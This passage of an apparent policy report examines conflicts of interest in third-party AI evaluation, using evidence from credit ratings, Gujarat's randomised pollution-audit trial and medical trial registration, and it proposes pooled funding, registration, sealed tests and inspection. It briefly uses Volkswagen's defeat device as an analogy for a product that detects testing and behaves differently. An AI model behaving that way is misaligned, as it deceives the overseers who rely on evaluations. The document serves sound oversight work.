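In 2009 the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In their theory of ratings shopping, a seller gets ratings from several agencies and publishes the best, and investors don't correct for this. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the seller gains more by choosing among their ratings.

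Suppose two honest agencies rate the same asset, and each agency's errors have a standard deviation of one grade. If the seller publishes only the higher rating, it will be about 0.56 grades too high on average. For an asset that is harder to judge, with a standard deviation of two grades, the excess doubles to 1.13 grades. This is best-of-N selection among raters instead of variants. AI ability is hard to judge and evaluators often disagree about it, so the theory predicts that developers will often shop for favorable evaluations.

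Payment may also change the ratings themselves. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Bias would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between companies that bring an agency more business and those that bring it less.

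In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge up front. An agency paid this way has less reason to inflate a rating to earn its fee, but the seller still chooses which agency to hire next time.

### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

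The two-year trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
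- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks more closely earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Rechecks at the other plants showed that auditors under the old system often underreported pollution. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the rechecks showed 59% above it. Auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit, compared with 19% in the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

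The reforms cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new rules, so better auditors can't explain the change.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest audit. The estimated effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, though they give good reasons to think those extreme readings were real.

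In 2015 Gujarat adopted the approach statewide, using software to assign auditors at random. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* reports that the scheme also included fixed fees and rechecks.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A central pool alone, for example, would still let plants look for a lenient auditor.

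### A common fund for AI testing

Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, would convene the founding members and provide the initial funding.

This copies one of Gujarat's four changes. If developers could still choose their evaluators, an evaluator that hoped to be chosen again would have a reason to test leniently. The fund would also need managers whom the developers couldn't appoint or dismiss. The industry's support for outside testing is qualified. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessment "where appropriate".

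Random assignment is harder in AI because evaluators aren't interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, and all of them measured the same pollutants with the same methods. An AI evaluator that specialises in long programming tasks can't easily take over a test of knowledge about biological weapons.

A fund would suit tests with public results. It would be a poor way to pay for the private testing that Arena sells, because developers use much of that testing to decide which product to release. A fund could pay for Arena's public rankings while Arena kept selling private tests, but Arena would still depend on developers for most of its income.

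### What registration did to medical trials

Selective disclosure has long been a problem in medicine too. A researcher could measure ten outcomes, find that a drug improved one, and present that one as the purpose of the trial. Trial registration makes this harder because researchers must name the main outcome in a public database before they know the results.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

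Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance, but none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported success.

Luck is very unlikely to explain a drop from 57% to 8%, but that doesn't mean registration caused it. Every trial switched at about the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have had the same effect. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge both points and don't claim to have shown that registration caused the drop.

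Comparing trials from the same period avoids some of these problems. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) examined 322 trials in 67 reviews. Within a review, trials registered late or never tended to show larger benefits than those registered on time. The ratio between the two groups' estimates was 0.81, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.02. This is in the same direction as Kaplan and Irvin's result, but it is not conclusive because the interval includes 1.

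### Why disclosure has to be compulsory and checked

There is better evidence that legal duties get results published. A 2007 US law required researchers to register many trials and report their results. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs before and after the law.

| Trials supporting drug approvals | Before the law | After the law |
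|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Reported results in the registry | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Trials without a positive result | 29 | 6 |
| Of those, never published | 10 | 0 |
| Of those, published with a misleading interpretation | 7 | 1 |

The rise in reporting is too large to be due to chance. The improvement in how researchers treated disappointing results is less certain, because only six trials with such results came after the law.

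Researchers who aren't legally required to report their results do so less often. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of 1,091 trials had summary results in the US registry five years after they ended. An earlier study found a reporting rate of 77% among trials that the law or a funder required to report, even though the authorities hardly ever imposed penalties.

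Registered results also need checking. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the registry with articles on late-stage trials in leading journals and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases.

Before testing, an AI developer could register which variants it will test, which result it will treat as the main one and how many tries each model gets. This would reveal the number of variants but, unlike the proposal by Singh and colleagues, would not require every private score to be published immediately. Arena could check the entries against its own records.

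An evaluator can also commit to its questions in advance without revealing them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, in which the people who write a test first publish a hash of the questions and answers, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, but nobody can practically work out the questions from the code. After the test, the organisers reveal a random sample of the questions, and anyone can recalculate the sample's codes to confirm that nobody altered those questions.

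Hashes don't show whether the test questions were good. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain what a test is for and what kind of user it represents, such as an ordinary customer, a specialist or someone trying to cause harm. According to UK AISI, the advice favours as much openness as possible but lets evaluators withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about weapons.

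The main objection to compulsory disclosure is that developers may switch platforms. If Arena published the number of private variants and Design Arena didn't, a developer with many variants could move its testing to Design Arena. Leading medical journals avoided this problem in 2005 by adopting a registration rule together. Even so, in Dechartres and colleagues' sample, only 52% of the trials that began after the rule took effect were registered on time. Arena and its competitors would need a similar joint rule, or a regulator would have to impose one.

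### Who checks the evaluators

Before the trial, Gujarat already had the kind of rules that people now propose for AI. It certified auditors every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still falsely reported almost three in ten readings as within the limit. Licensing auditors did little good while the plants paid them and nobody rechecked their work.

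Inspection seems to work better. In 2002 the United States put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Some foreign governments wouldn't let the board inspect auditors in their countries. In 2016 the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than those it couldn't inspect. Countries that allowed inspections may have had better auditors anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

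An AI inspector could rerun a random fifth of each evaluator's tests. If an evaluator falsified five results, the inspector would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of rechecking at least one of them.

Small favours would be harder to catch, because scores vary by chance. When two scores each rest on 1,000 votes, their difference has a standard error of about 15.5 points, so one recheck isn't enough to detect a ten-point favour. Averaging ten rechecks reduces the standard error to 4.9 points, which is just small enough to detect it if the evaluator favours the same customer every time. Gujarat's accuracy pay also depended on an average over many readings.

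### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page calls a standard and checklist for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, its conditions cover access to models, pay that depends on the findings, and recusal of people with a conflict of interest. Evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, through a forum that Transluce founded and chairs.

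The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its September 2026 letter about evaluators who work inside a developer. It wants them to keep full editorial control and take no reward that depends on what they find. It also wants developers not to own or govern them, or do other significant business with them. Arena would fail that last condition, because developers are its main customers. METR could meet it more easily, although it acknowledges that developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

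Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the Forum, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1 has large gaps. He writes that its employment check misses people who recently left a developer, used to consult for one or have a job offer from one. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor owns them but doesn't expressly forbid competitors from controlling them. Donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

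Stricter wording could close most of those gaps. The problem Bak-Coleman raises about future access is harder to fix. An evaluator that wants a developer to invite it back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money and has no personal ties. In Gujarat, random assignment largely removed that reason, since a plant couldn't choose its next auditor. An evaluator's code of conduct can't remove it by itself, because the developer decides whom to let in.

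*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines the Forum's twelve member organisations. Many grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have spent heavily on AI safety. People also move between evaluators and developers. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI.

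These ties are conflicts of interest, but they don't show that the evaluators flatter developers. METR published pointed criticism of Anthropic after working inside the company. Still, twelve organisations with similar donors and staff may overlook the same things, and adding another similar organisation wouldn't help much.

### Auditors, accreditation and government institutes

AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI staff, wants to make AI audits more like those in established industries. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI and colleagues at 27 other institutions set out eight principles for audits, including independence, access to information and continuous monitoring. They also propose four assurance levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period up to continuous checking designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor.

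Assurance levels could help readers see how much work supports a claim that an outsider tested a model. At present, an auditor who used only a model's public version and one who examined its training can both say they assessed the model. AVERI's scheme is still a proposal, and no law requires developers to reach any of its levels.

Badly designed audits could make matters worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poor system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". If a law shielded developers from some lawsuits when an accredited auditor approved a model, developers would look for the most lenient auditor, as bond sellers look for the agency that will give them the best rating. The auditor's approval would also make it harder for injured people to win in court.

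Accreditation can also keep out small evaluators. A university group may have the money for one good test but not for a yearly inspection, secure offices and a legal department. If accreditation were compulsory for every published test, large commercial evaluators would face less competition and some useful criticism would never be published. A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring accreditation only for tests that developers use to meet a legal duty.

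Governments have started to write shared guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). The network consists of institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya. The document calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI, but it isn't binding, and the network doesn't license evaluators.

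The institutes can test models themselves and have no models to sell, but their staff and computing are limited. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of both to start by asking what decision a test will inform. Governments may also want a national company to do well, so public funding reduces the commercial conflict of interest but doesn't remove all others.

### Getting in without giving the test away

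Access matters because a product can behave differently when its maker knows someone is testing it. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. It had passed the official laboratory test because its software detected the test and switched on the full pollution controls. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because they could get the cars like anyone else.

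An AI evaluator can similarly buy access to a public model under an ordinary customer's name. That doesn't work for unreleased models. It also exposes the test questions, which is why ARC Prize declined to run its verified test on Claude Fable 5.

Evaluators must normally give their questions to the developer in readable form, because developers almost never share a leading model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, Google and the nonprofit OpenMined tried to avoid this in 2026 by testing Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see.

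The pilot relied on hardware attestation. A processor with this feature signs a record of the software running on it. Before releasing the questions or the weights, each side can check that the machine is running the agreed software and not a program that would copy them. The agreed rules allowed Google to hide parts of its code.

The pilot shows that a private test of a private model is technically possible, but it still required some trust in Google, and the participants couldn't verify everything. A record from a test machine also doesn't show that customers later get the same model. To check that, someone would have to compare the test record with one from the machines that serve customers.

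PeerBench would make sealed testing routine, with every model run in the same closed environment on questions kept secret until the test begins. Developers of any size could enter on the same terms and pay only for computing. Wohnig and colleagues would also replace a fixed share of the questions each round, since some will leak anyway.

Replacement works slowly if the organisers choose which questions to replace at random. If they replaced 20% per round, about a third of the leaked questions would still be in use after five rounds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Replacing the oldest questions first would clear them all in five rounds. But hard, expert-checked questions are expensive to produce.

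A sealed test also gives its question writers a lot of power. Dave and colleagues' simulation suggests that a secret test can make scores more misleading if it rewards the wrong abilities. PeerBench would therefore publish old questions for other people to review, but readers would learn about a bad question only after it had affected the scores.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The strongest legal duties are in the European Union. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using standardised methods. The Act itself doesn't require them to hire an outside evaluator, but it allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. The Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover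 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific about outside evaluation. It asks companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with building weapons. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out.

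A developer can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. After release, signatories should also give outside evaluators free access for further research and shouldn't train on the evaluators' questions without permission.

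The Code leaves some important terms vague. It doesn't explain how much access is "appropriate" in practice. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how much outside evaluators were involved in their catastrophic risk assessments. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans that would go further. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, and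 that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

| Measure | Status | What it does about outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Lets the Commission demand access and appoint experts |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | Asks for outside tests of systemic risks, with exceptions |
| California's 2025 law | Binding law | Requires developers to disclose outsiders' involvement |
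| AEF-1 and the 2026 letter | Voluntary | Set conditions for independence and access |
| Government network's guidance | Advice | Describes good testing practice |
| AVERI's assurance levels | Proposal | Would grade how thorough an audit is |

These measures mostly address dangerous models. They don't make Arena disclose how many variants a developer tested, or stop a company from filling a launch chart with rivals that make its own model look good. A developer could meet all its European duties on systemic risk and still advertise a score that was high by luck.

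### Where the comparisons break down

Most AI test results go out of date sooner than the results of a pollution audit or a drug trial. Claude Fable 5's June scores were out of date by July, when Anthropic restored the model with a new safety filter. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that one test cannot permanently verify an AI system, because the same input can produce different outputs and updates can change the system's behaviour. A certificate would need an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. An evaluator that spends three months on each audit may finish after the developer has replaced the model.

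Honest reports in Gujarat also worked because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. A critical report on an AI model may have no effect on the developer if customers don't read it and no regulator can use it.

A similar trial for AI would be worth running, but it would be unlikely to give a clear answer. Suppose developers released 30 leading models in a year, and a government institute assigned evaluators at random for half of them. If false results were as common as in Gujarat and the reform worked as well as it did there, we would expect about four false results in the ordinary group and one in the reformed group. Even if the reform had no effect, five false results would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

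The trial would be more informative if each evaluator ran many tests per model and a second team rechecked a random sample. Arena could also quickly test a disclosure rule by showing the number of private variants to a random half of its visitors and asking both halves how much they trust the top score. That would show whether visitors use the information, but not whether developers would change their behavior.

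The table below matches the main distortions to the best-supported rules. "Strong" means a randomised trial, "moderate" means consistent comparisons that can't prove cause, and "theoretical" means proofs, calculations or simulations.

| Distortion | Rule | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators please the developers that pay them | Random assignment, pooled pay and rechecks together | Strong in pollution control, untested in AI |
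| Developers publish only their best results | Compulsory registration before testing, with checks | Moderate in medicine, untested in AI |
| Luck inflates the chosen variant's score | Score on fresh votes only | Theoretical, but the mathematics is simple and secure |
| Clones give a developer extra chances | You-Rank-We-Rank, or a limit on similar models | Theoretical |
| Uneven sampling and retirement | Publish sampling rates and keep comparing old models with new ones | Theoretical, plus one outside audit of Arena |
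| The released model differs from the tested one | Retest after release and compare signed records | Clear cases show the problem; one pilot tried part of the remedy |
| Models get different numbers of tries | Report scores with tries and cost | Direct tests show that budgets change scores |
| Developers train for the test | Tune every model before testing | Theoretical, plus one small experiment |
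| Developers see the questions in advance | Sealed tests with regular replacement | One pilot and a prototype |
| Evaluators soften reports to keep their access | A legal right of access and random assignment | Moderate to strong for parts of the rule in other fields, untested in AI |
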